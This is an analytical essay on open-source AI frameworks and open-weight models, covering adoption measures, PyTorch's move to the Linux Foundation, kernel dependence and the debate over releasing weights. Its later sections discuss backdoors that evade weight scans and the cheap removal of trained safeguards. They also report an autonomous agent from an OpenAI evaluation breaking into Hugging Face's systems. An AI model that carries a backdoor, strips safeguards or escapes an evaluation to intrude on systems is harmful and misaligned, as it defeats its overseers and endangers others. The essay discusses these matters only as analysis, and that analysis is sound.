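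Counting contributors gives a different result from the other measures. *Understanding the OSS Communities of Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) found that 3,288 people had contributed code to TensorFlow and 2,792 to PyTorch. TensorFlow also had twice as many people discussing bugs and requests. These totals include people who left years ago, which favors TensorFlow, the older project. Over time, fewer new core developers joined each project.

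### How Chinese models overtook American ones

Most figures on model adoption come from Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that its site had 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and more than 500,000 datasets.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, used the site's records to follow about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They left out image generators, as well as embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They assigned each model to the region where its developer is headquartered.

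| Developer's region | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9-fold |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1-fold |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5-fold |

Chinese models passed American ones in downloads in late July 2025. They received about 62 percent of all the downloads in the year covered by the table.

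The Chinese lead comes almost entirely from Alibaba's Qwen family, which had 942 million downloads. All other Chinese models together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. The share of new derivative models built on Qwen rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Meta's share fell from a peak of 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent. The 69 percent figure covers a single month, in which Alibaba also released Qwen3.5. It is safer to quote Qwen's usual share since May 2025, which Lambert and Brand put at 40 percent or more.

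About 75 percent of these downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Among models with at least 250 billion weights, DeepSeek led with 47 percent of downloads. A ranking by total downloads therefore mostly shows who makes popular small models and is a poor way to judge a release like Kimi K3.

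Quality probably explains part of the change. On Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, about seven months before the change in downloads. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption because people choose the best model by default. This explains DeepSeek's success better than Qwen's, because people who download a small model have already given up some quality to save memory, and Qwen offers them many sizes.

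### Which is easier to abandon?

People can stop using a model much faster than a framework. In January 2025 Meta had 37.4 percent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter. By August none of its models was among the ten most-used open models, the only ones Lambert and Brand had data on each month. Use of a new model can grow just as quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and the model had 27.2 percent of open-model tokens the next month.

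Customers who reach models through a service like OpenRouter may only have to change one line of code to switch models, although careful ones also retest their prompts. A team leaving TensorFlow has to rewrite its programs, convert its saved models and learn new tools, which helps explain why TensorFlow stayed in production use years after most researchers had stopped using it. Coding agents can do much of the rewriting, but someone still has to check that the new version gives the same results.

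Builders who have fine-tuned a model can't switch to another as easily. An adapter trained for Llama won't work on Qwen, because it consists of adjustments to Llama's weights. The builder can reuse the training data, and repeating a small fine-tuning run is cheap, but testing the new model could take days. Early in 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western ones, even though Meta had stopped updating them.

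Users can also keep old weights for as long as they like, but an old framework gradually becomes harder to use because somebody has to fix its security problems and make it work with new chips.

### Why published counts disagree

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues examined a much wider range of models than Lambert and Brand did, including image generators and embedding models. Their data cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, those from Chinese developers received 17.1 percent of downloads and those from American developers 15.8 percent.

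That is a far smaller lead than in the ATOM figures, partly because the two counts attribute copies differently. Unaffiliated users had 33.8 percent of the downloads and international or online groups had 23.8 percent. Many of them publish adapted versions of other developers' models. Three groups that mainly repackage models to make them smaller or easier to run together had more than 22 percent. If 100 people download a compressed Qwen model from one of these groups, those downloads are added to the group's total in a count by uploader, but to Alibaba's in a count by base model.

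The choice of whether to count copies affects some developers much more than others. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an AI-written analysis of Hugging Face data, estimated that copies on other people's accounts received 70 percent of the September downloads of Mistral's models, 38 percent of Qwen's and only 8 percent of OpenAI's. An automated analysis needs checking before anyone relies on it, but differences this large could change how developers rank by downloads.

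News coverage can add to the confusion. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cited the same research project for shares of 44.2 percent for China and 27.9 percent for the United States. It listed 2.7 billion downloads for China alone, more than the paper's total for all countries over five years, so the two sets of figures must use different counting rules. The larger numbers may have come from the project's public dashboard, which uses less precise data than the paper.

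Longpre and colleagues also measured whether downloads were concentrated among a few developers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of their shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

One way to measure concentration is to square each developer's share of downloads and add the squares. Three developers with 50, 30 and 20 percent of downloads give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, while ten developers with equal shares give 0.10. By this measure, concentration fell after 2022, when thousands of people began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion. It started rising again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

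Newer figures still put Qwen first but differ on the size of its lead. In August 2026, Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion for Qwen so far in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*). Alibaba's total may include downloads from other sites.

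Counts of Qwen derivatives also differ. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, while the Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Even the lower figure is 4.7 times the number for Llama.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it counts | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Stars or likes | People who clicked to show interest | Takes no effort, and few people remove a star when they stop using something |
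| Downloads | Requests for the files | Automated systems repeat them, and one copy can serve thousands of people |
| Dependent projects | Public software that needs the release | Misses private software and includes abandoned projects |
| Derivatives | Published models adapted from this one | Includes trivial copies and spam, and misses private models |
| Tokens served | Text that a service processed with the model | Misses laptops and private servers, and gives more weight to long-winded models |

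A model's download count can differ widely from the number of people who use it. If a software project tests its code 200 times a day, each time on a fresh machine that downloads a small model, it adds 6,000 downloads a month, although nobody reads the model's output. A bank that downloads Kimi K3 once and offers it to 10,000 employees adds one download. The first case resembles that of vLLM, whose automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022 that few people now use for anything else.

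To reduce this problem, Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user, per model, per day, and only if the model was less than a year old at the time. The daily limit would cut the 6,000 to about 30 if the system recognized all the test machines as one user. In a 2026 revision, they also tried a six-month age limit and no age limit. Concentration still fell and then rose again, but with no age limit, old models such as BERT made up much more of the total.

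The age limit also excludes real use. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes. Many of those downloads must be automated, but some probably come from working search systems whose owners see no reason to replace an old model that still works. The example also shows that likes can be a poor measure of use.

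Derivatives are better evidence of commitment, since somebody had to adapt the model. Lambert and Brand count only those with more than five downloads and leave out copies that merely change the file format, but their count still included a wave of spam in June 2024. It can also include a student's one-dollar experiment, yet it misses important commercial models that are kept private. One example is Composer, which the coding company Cursor made by fine-tuning a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects.

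Token counts are the most direct measure of use, but the published counts come from a few services with a small share of the market. Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter overrepresents models that people can't easily reach through another API. Token counts also make a model that takes 2,000 tokens to answer a question appear ten times as popular as one that takes 200, even if both answer the same number of questions.

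The best measure of adoption therefore depends on the release. For a framework, the number of dependent projects is a good measure, because it shows how many projects would have to replace the framework if it disappeared. For a small model, the number of derivatives is more informative than the number of downloads. For a model as large as K3, which most people use through a host, the number of tokens processed is a better measure.

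### Adjusting for size and age

Comparing a new model of 120 billion weights with an old one of 4 billion by downloads is unfair in two ways. The small model runs on more computers, and the old one has had longer to accumulate downloads. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = D / C

D is the model's total downloads a given number of days after release. C is the tenth-highest total at that age among popular models in the same size class. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at the same age.

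Two models had almost the same number of downloads after 60 days:

| Model | Size class | D | C | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 to 5 billion weights | 6.3 million | 1.54 million | 4.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B | 100 to 250 billion weights | 6.5 million | 475,000 | 13.7 |

Qwen's result is good for a small model, while OpenAI's is exceptional for a large one. On raw downloads they would look equally successful.

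The score depends heavily on the comparison group. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, January 2026) described an earlier version that divided by the median of the top ten models instead of the tenth-highest total. That version gave GPT-OSS 120B a score of 24 for the same 6.5 million downloads. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

The adjustment can't distinguish downloads by people from downloads by automated systems either. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a score of 0.59, which suggested a disappointing release. By May 23, 2026, it had 16 million, the fourth-highest total among the largest models. Many builders may have adopted it late, or a few automated systems may have started downloading it every day.

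## Finding out who controls an adopted toolkit or model

PyTorch's permissive license gives nobody a say in the next version. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, call the freedom to use a technology "access rights" and the power to decide its future "control rights". A builder can learn about access rights from the license but needs to ask other questions to find out who holds control rights.

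| Question | Where to look | PyTorch | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves changes? | Governance page; list of people who can accept code | Its maintainers, though in mid-2024 only Meta employees could complete the last step | Moonshot |
| Who pays the maintainers? | Employers of the most active contributors | Mostly Meta, up to 2024 | Moonshot |
| Who owns the name? | Trademark policy | The Linux Foundation | Moonshot |
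| Which chips does it run best on? | Installation page or model card; the hardware used for tests | Nvidia's, with growing support for others | The model card lists Nvidia hardware |
| Who decides whether there will be a next version? | Whoever has the money, people and data to make one | The project's maintainers and funders, or anyone willing to maintain a copy | Moonshot |

The answers for K3 are simple because one company does everything. PyTorch is harder to judge because its official governance differs from how it works in practice. Meta runs its own products on the latest PyTorch code, so the public code mirrors an internal copy that only current Meta employees could change. Yue and Nagle found that this was still true in July 2024, almost two years after Meta formally gave up control.

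### PyTorch's move to the Linux Foundation

In September 2022 Meta announced that it was handing PyTorch to a new foundation run by the Linux Foundation. A board of companies would vote on business and strategy, while the existing maintainers kept making daily technical decisions. The first board members were Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The license stayed the same, so any effect of the move should come from the change in control.

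Yue and Nagle collected the code changes to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023. Of the 4,138 contributors, 1,402 worked for Meta and 569 for other companies. Including outside contributors to TensorFlow, which served as a comparison, the total from other companies was 964 people at 72 firms.

For every person and month, the researchers recorded whether the person had changed any code. They then used difference-in-differences, the method Rock used for TensorFlow, to compare company employees with people who had no known company. They treated April to September 2022 as a separate transition period because a few companies had heard about the plan before the announcement. Their regression results imply these average chances that a contributor was active in a given month:

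| Contributors | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta employees | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers' employees | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other companies' employees | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

For all outside companies together, the chance rose from 11.2 to 15.0 percent. Yue and Nagle call this an increase of about 25 percent, but they divided the rise by the later figure. Dividing by the earlier one, as is usual, gives 35 percent. The chance rose more for outside companies than for unaffiliated people, and this difference was statistically significant during the transition but not afterward, when the data were noisier.

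The lasting increase came from chip makers, whose participation roughly doubled. The paper's figure of 47 percent understates this, partly because it also divides the increase by the later level rather than the earlier one. Participation by app developers and cloud providers, who use PyTorch, did not change significantly.

Meta's participation rose before the announcement and then dropped back to about its earlier level, so whether it fell overall depends on the starting date. The decline isn't significant in the main analysis, which includes two years before the transition, but it is when the researchers include only one. Meta also chose when to give up control, so it may already have planned to spend less on PyTorch. Overall, the project gained few regular contributors.

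ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement, and the excitement that followed could have made chip makers contribute more anyway. TensorFlow is a useful comparison because its governance did not change. Relative to other outside companies, chip makers' monthly participation rose by about 11.6 percentage points in PyTorch and 1.8 in TensorFlow. The 9.8-point difference is statistically significant. The increase in PyTorch also began before ChatGPT was released.

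This is good evidence that something specific to PyTorch attracted chip makers. But it can't fully separate the effect of the new governance from that of PyTorch's growing popularity. A chip maker might have moved engineers from TensorFlow to PyTorch because most researchers already used it. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, although Yue and Nagle say the foundation had no role in the study.

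### Why chip makers cared who was in charge

Yue and Nagle explain the result with the hold-up problem. A company that spends money to fit its product to someone else's technology is in a weak position afterward, because it can't get the money back if the owner changes course. If it expects this, it may never invest.

Suppose a chip maker could spend K to make PyTorch run well on its chips. The work is worth V if PyTorch keeps supporting those chips and R if it stops, and the chance that it stops is q. The company should go ahead if

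(1 − q)V + qR > K

Let K be $10 million and V be $15 million. For the chip maker, R is close to zero because customers will buy only chips that the standard version of PyTorch supports. If the company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Meta will stop supporting its chip, the investment is worth $9 million, which is less than K, so the company does not invest. If a board with several members reduces that chance to 10 percent, the investment is worth $13.5 million, and the company invests.

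An app developer with the same costs faces less risk, because if it disagrees with Meta it can keep using PyTorch, and the commands its programs rely on will probably stay much the same. If R is $12 million, the developer's investment is worth $13.8 million even with the 40 percent risk. It would contribute under either form of governance, which fits the lack of change among users.

A chip maker could also copy PyTorch and maintain its own version, since the license allows this. But it would have to keep updating that version as the main one changed, and persuade customers to install it.

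Of the chip makers that Yue and Nagle charted, only Nvidia did not increase its contributions to PyTorch. This may be because it had already been contributing for years and had little reason to worry that Meta would stop supporting its chips, which most PyTorch users were running.

### Why companies give their work away

Meta gave up formal control of software it had funded for years. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines companies' reasons for 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, using their proposals before donating, their blog posts afterward, a questionnaire and interviews.

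Companies donated software to attract outside contributors, lower development costs and influence industry standards, among other reasons. According to Osborne, shared control makes these benefits possible because rivals are more willing to work on software that no single company owns. Individual developers, rather than top management, often proposed and organized the donations. But companies may leave their less attractive reasons out of proposals and blog posts, which are public arguments for a donation.

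Osborne quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling Meta's shareholders that the wide use of PyTorch had "been very valuable for us", because Meta could easily adopt outside research that used it. Meta would benefit in this way even if it did not control PyTorch, as long as researchers kept using it.

Donating software to a foundation does not always spread control widely. Osborne cites research finding that about 10 percent of the companies involved in OpenStack, a cloud software project run by a foundation, made 80 percent of the code changes.

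*The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation* (Emery, Lim and Ye, 2024) uses share price movements to estimate how much US public companies gain from the projects they publish on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The average estimate was $842,000 per project, revised to $849,000 in a 2025 version of the paper. The 2024 version valued all the projects together at nearly $25 billion. Projects with fully permissive licenses were generally worth less to their owners, which makes sense if those licenses also let competitors benefit.

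These estimates are not suited to valuing a particular release. For a company worth $10 billion, $849,000 is less than a hundredth of 1 percent of its value, and its share price can easily move a hundred times that much in a day for other reasons. Only an average over thousands of projects could detect an effect this small. ABFER's *Discussion*, a set of conference slides about the paper, raises two further problems. Investors may have been reacting to what a release suggested about the company's strategy, and the published projects may not be typical because companies choose which ones to publish.

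### Can openness make large companies stronger?

In their 2024 Nature article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that open releases can help people inspect, reuse and extend AI systems. But they argue that building a large system also takes chips, data and labor, and that a few companies control most of these even when the framework is free.

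The article also argues that free tools can strengthen the companies that sponsor them. If outsiders build with a company's framework, their work fits easily into its products. Companies can then point to this openness when they argue against regulation, even though they control the scarce resources as firmly as before.

Several findings support parts of this argument. Rock found that the companies with the most AI skills gained when TensorFlow was released, and Zuckerberg described a similar benefit from PyTorch. The cost comparison showed that a toolkit alone is little help to a builder who can't afford chips.

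The best reply is that users have to depend on someone, and open releases make it easier to leave. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from July 2026, argues that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider or losing what they have built. When hosts compete to offer the same model, an unhappy customer can change hosts and keep the model. Google's sponsorship of TensorFlow didn't stop researchers from moving to PyTorch.

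Nvidia stands to gain from open models because every company that hosts one needs chips. Its letter makes a good argument about dependence on model developers, but Nvidia sells the hardware, so the letter is a weak answer to the concern about who owns it.

Widder and colleagues are right that openness alone will not let most people build a leading model. But a release that falls short of this demanding standard can still lower prices and make its owner easier to replace. Their argument is stronger against claims that a release has "democratized" AI than as a reason to keep the toolkit or model private. Keeping it private would not change who controls the chips and data, and users would lose the option to leave the owner.

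### Who decides on the next model

PyTorch grows through many small changes that maintainers can read, test and accept one at a time. Outsiders can't contribute to an open-weight model this way. They control the versions they fine-tune but have almost no say over the developer's next model. For example, if a hospital fine-tunes Kimi K2 on medical text, Moonshot can't simply add the hospital's adjustments to K3, because K3 has a different design and its own weights. Moonshot could use the hospital's data or copy its method, but that would be Moonshot's choice.

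Governments that build on foreign models are in a similar position. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's creators, counts 139 projects, 50 of which are language models. Developers have disclosed how they built 40 of those 50. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and four did both. In August, CNAS (2026) reported that Meta's Llama was still the most common base.

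Meta has since kept the weights of a newer model, Muse Spark, private, but it still releases some models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to Meta's announcement of Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal device. A project built on Llama can keep the weights it has or move to Glimmer, but it cannot download Spark.

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept those of GPT-4 private, and released GPT-OSS in 2025. Moonshot still publishes its largest models, but between K2 and K3 it added a condition for hosting companies. None of these decisions took away weights that people had already downloaded, but they did affect what builders could plan to use next.

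The developer may not have final control. CNAS published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* in October 2026, after China proposed export controls that could signal a retreat from its long support for open models. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke says she thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off releases, though it is not doing so now.

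The hold-up problem applies here too, although adapting a model is often much cheaper than supporting a new chip. The African-language project adapted Llama for about $1,000 in computing, so losing access to future versions would waste little money. A government that has trained thousands of officials to use one model family and built services around it has more to lose. It can reduce the risk by keeping its own copies of the weights and fine-tuning data, and by testing its services on a second family before it needs to switch. This protects what it has already built, but it still needs someone to release a better base model.

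### How toolkits decide which chips builders can use

Control over a toolkit also affects hardware. How fast a chip runs a model depends on kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular type of chip. If poor kernels leave a chip working at 10 percent of its peak speed instead of 40 percent, every token takes four times as much chip time, so a cheap chip can cost more to use than an expensive one.

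Nvidia benefits because PyTorch and the main serving programs already run well on its chips. Its competitors have to write kernels for their chips and update them as the software changes. This kind of investment grew after PyTorch changed hands. For example, Google's contributions to PyTorch went almost entirely into making it work on Google's own chips.

DeepSeek has begun to do this work for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that it published Ascend support for several of its tools on September 30, 2026. They describe the arrangement as a trade. DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove that its chips can handle such models.

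In December DeepSeek went further and released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips for customers, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. The release includes improved kernels and code for managing memory, moving data between chips and scheduling requests. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's own performance figures. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 0.28 seconds, and the model then generated about 138 tokens per second in a single conversation.

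One of the figures needs care. DeepSeek says that each chip can handle about 930,000 input tokens per second, but on average 97.2 percent of those tokens were already in its cache, a store of results from earlier requests. The chip had to process only the rest:

930,000 × (1 − 0.972) ≈ 26,000 tokens per second

A coding agent that rereads the same files many times can benefit from the cache, but a company that uses the model to read thousands of different contracts once each can expect a figure closer to 26,000.

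For a builder who can get Huawei chips but not Nvidia's, this release could be as useful as a new set of weights. Before it, the builder could download a strong model, but to run it at a competitive speed they would have had to write much of this code or wait for someone else to write it. The code is for inference, so it doesn't show that the chips are practical for pretraining.

Adopting a free model may also create a new dependence. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China's free models repeat Huawei's strategy in telecommunications, because the free weights lead customers to buy the products around them. DeepSeek's open code makes this easier for Huawei, but customers can run the weights on other chips if good kernels exist for those chips.

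Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. If DeepSeek's engineers then write their fastest code for Huawei's Ascend chips first, builders with Nvidia chips may have to write their own kernels to get the same speed from a new DeepSeek model.

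## Whether the case for open-source software carries over to model weights

Lock-in is a small part of NVIDIA's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which bases its broader case for releasing weights on the history of open-source software. The letter was published on July 24, 2026, while US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese models. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft shepherded it. The 25 original signatories included Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, but Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) counted 235 signatories by the end of the week. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic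 as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

### What the letter and the reply claim

The letter's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Open-source developers shared code that anyone could study, change and improve, and their software now supports most of the internet.
2. Open weights can do the same for AI, because organizations can build on advanced models without training their own.
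3. Companies that build on the same models compete, which lowers prices, and customers keep control of their data.
4. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
5. Outsiders who can examine a model can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

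On July 27 Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he denies that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, a danger he says is the same whether or not that government releases the weights. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

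The word "necessarily" makes the two sides look further apart than they are. The letter's signatories claim only that openness "may be" an important path to safety. The real disagreement is about timing. The signatories want restrictions to follow demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants tests before release. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell products that use open ones or the chips that run them.

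Whether the software precedent supports the letter depends on which property of software one has in mind.

| Question | Framework | Weights | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders find faults? | Yes, by reading and running the code | Yes, by testing, but rarely by reading | Partly |
| Can one fix reach everyone? | Mostly, as users update | No, because adapted copies need separate work | Poorly |
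| What must a user add to do harm? | Data, many chips and skill | Enough chips to run it, and sometimes a little fine-tuning | No |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it help defenders more? | Usually | Depends on the type of attack | Sometimes |
| Does it spread competition? | Yes, though sponsors keep some power | Among hosts and adapters, less among developers of new models | Partly |

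### Finding faults

A programmer who gets a wrong result from PyTorch can trace it to a line of code, explain the mistake and propose a fix. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) cites the open-source principle that "many eyes make all bugs shallow".

Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers this way. Outsiders can still test an open-weight model as much as they like, check its developer's claims and study its internal activity, as the researchers who found the refusal pattern did. Often they can show that a fault exists but can't find its cause. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The overuse may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but people without the data can only guess.

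Deliberate faults are harder to find. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for some kinds of model, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with a complete description of the model. The attacker can use the agreed training method and data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training, so publishing the method and data would not expose the backdoor.

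Less careful attackers leave traces in a model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scanned the weights of two small language models without running them. The scan correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but it found none of the 16 that an attacker had designed to evade it.

Software can contain hidden sabotage too, but reviewers are more likely to spot it in readable code than in weights. Open weights are still easier to check than closed ones, because nobody outside the company can try Khilar's scan on a model available only through an API.

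### Repairing faults, and the PyTorch incident of 2022

On December 30, 2022, the PyTorch team learned that some users had been installing malicious software since Christmas along with PyTorch's nightly build, a test version with the latest changes. The build needed a package called torchtriton, which the team kept on its own server. Someone had uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, and the standard installer gave PyPI's version priority.

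According to PyTorch, when a program on a Linux computer loaded the package, the package collected system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them to an outside server. Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader later said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data.

The stable version of PyTorch did not have the problem. For the nightly version, the team replaced the dependency with one under a new name and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. It also removed the affected builds, asked PyPI to delete the malicious package, and gave users commands to check their computers and uninstall the software.

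Public source code did not prevent this attack, because the attacker exploited the way the software reached users. But the repair was fast and fairly complete. A change in one place protected everyone who installed the software afterward, and earlier users could check for certain whether they had the bad package. The team could not retrieve stolen files, so anyone whose keys had leaked still had to replace them.

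A fault in a model's weights is harder to repair than one in open-source software. Suppose Alibaba discovered that one of its Qwen models gave dangerous advice about a common medicine. It could publish corrected weights, and companies using the original could download them. But a company that had fine-tuned the original would have to fine-tune the new version and test it again. Qwen has more than 150,000 derivatives, by the lower of the published counts.

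*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that such fixes work only if other developers choose to adopt them. It adds that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so a fix may not survive the next adaptation.

Software updates are often voluntary too, but the more important difference is in users' incentives. People with a compromised copy of PyTorch are its victims, so they want the fix, while people who chose a model because it helps them commit fraud have no reason to replace it with one that refuses.

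### What a user has to add

A framework can't help anyone write convincing scam messages until somebody uses it to train a model. Training a model like Kimi K2 costs about $6 million in chip time, but anyone who downloads K2 can use it without doing that training.

Safeguards do little to change this. Some are separate programs, such as filters that check a chatbot's answers, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people can easily disable them. Developers train other safeguards into the weights, but Nobel and colleagues report that a determined person can remove these for less than $200. A license can forbid harmful uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers often have limited means of enforcing it.

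Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because these models need so much computing power. This argument is stronger for fine-tuning a model than for running one. Changing all of K3's weights would take hundreds of chips, but a small criminal group could afford the $71 an hour it costs to run the model.

The same low requirements help people with good reasons to avoid a company's servers. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident who plans a protest with a model on her own laptop, so that no company has a record the government could demand. She could not do this with PyTorch alone. Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI, admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the agents that activists need.

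### Withdrawing a release

PyTorch's maintainers could delete the nightly builds from their server but not from users' computers. Microsoft had the same problem in April 2024, when its researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2 and deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media reported that people who had already downloaded the model uploaded it elsewhere.

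Released weights, like released source code, can't be recalled. This similarity doesn't help the case for releasing weights, because it makes a mistake about how much harm a release could do permanent. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a post by the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, favors open weights but treats irreversibility as the best argument for restricting them. If a model made mass killing much easier, its release could be the last point at which anyone had real control. The author had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model did this, but expected that one eventually would.

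Neither a framework nor model weights can be recalled once released, so permanence alone doesn't justify treating weights more strictly. Any justification has to come from differences in what people can do with each.

### Attackers and defenders

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because maintainers can fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without showing that it applied to their own work. In their framework, the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders depends on whether an adequate defense is possible and whether others would have made the same discovery anyway.

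If a maintainer can fix a software flaw in three days and attackers need two weeks to exploit it, publication gives careful users 11 days to update. Amodei expects the reverse in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. Giving more people the same model would not shorten that time enough to matter.

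An incident from the same month supports the letter's argument about cybersecurity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems. Staff tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

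Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion had come from models in one of its evaluations. So a company that keeps its best models closed had lost control of an AI system, and an open model had helped with the response.

This is a useful example, but it concerns one attack, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The company said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could solve part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, although those defenders would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

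The case for open-source software often carries over to model weights when the threat is an attack on computers, because a fix can spread in days. The case is much weaker for attacks on people's bodies, because nobody can install an update to protect them.

### Competition

Open-source software lets outsiders improve a project or start a rival. Nobel and colleagues give Linux as an example of outsiders improving a project, because Intel and AMD both add code that makes it work well on their chips. Apple created a rival when it built its operating system Darwin from existing open code. But Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta did not release the training data.

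Open weights alone allow work that resembles forks, or independent versions of a project, so the claim that the two are incompatible goes too far. The African-language researchers took Llama in a direction that Meta had not, and the company behind Cursor built a commercial model on Chinese weights. Unlike software forks, however, these projects build on a base model that their developers can't rebuild.

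The evidence on hosting supports the letter's argument more, because companies that host the same open model compete on price, but they do not compete with the model's developer to build the next model.

The US telecommunications agency NTIA warns that open weights could make the industry seem more competitive while a few companies still control most of the computing power and skilled people. It adds that today's dominant technology companies grew up at a time when open-source software was widely embraced. This weakens the letter's precedent even for software, because free code let many new companies start but did not stop a few from becoming enormous.

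### Older arguments about openness

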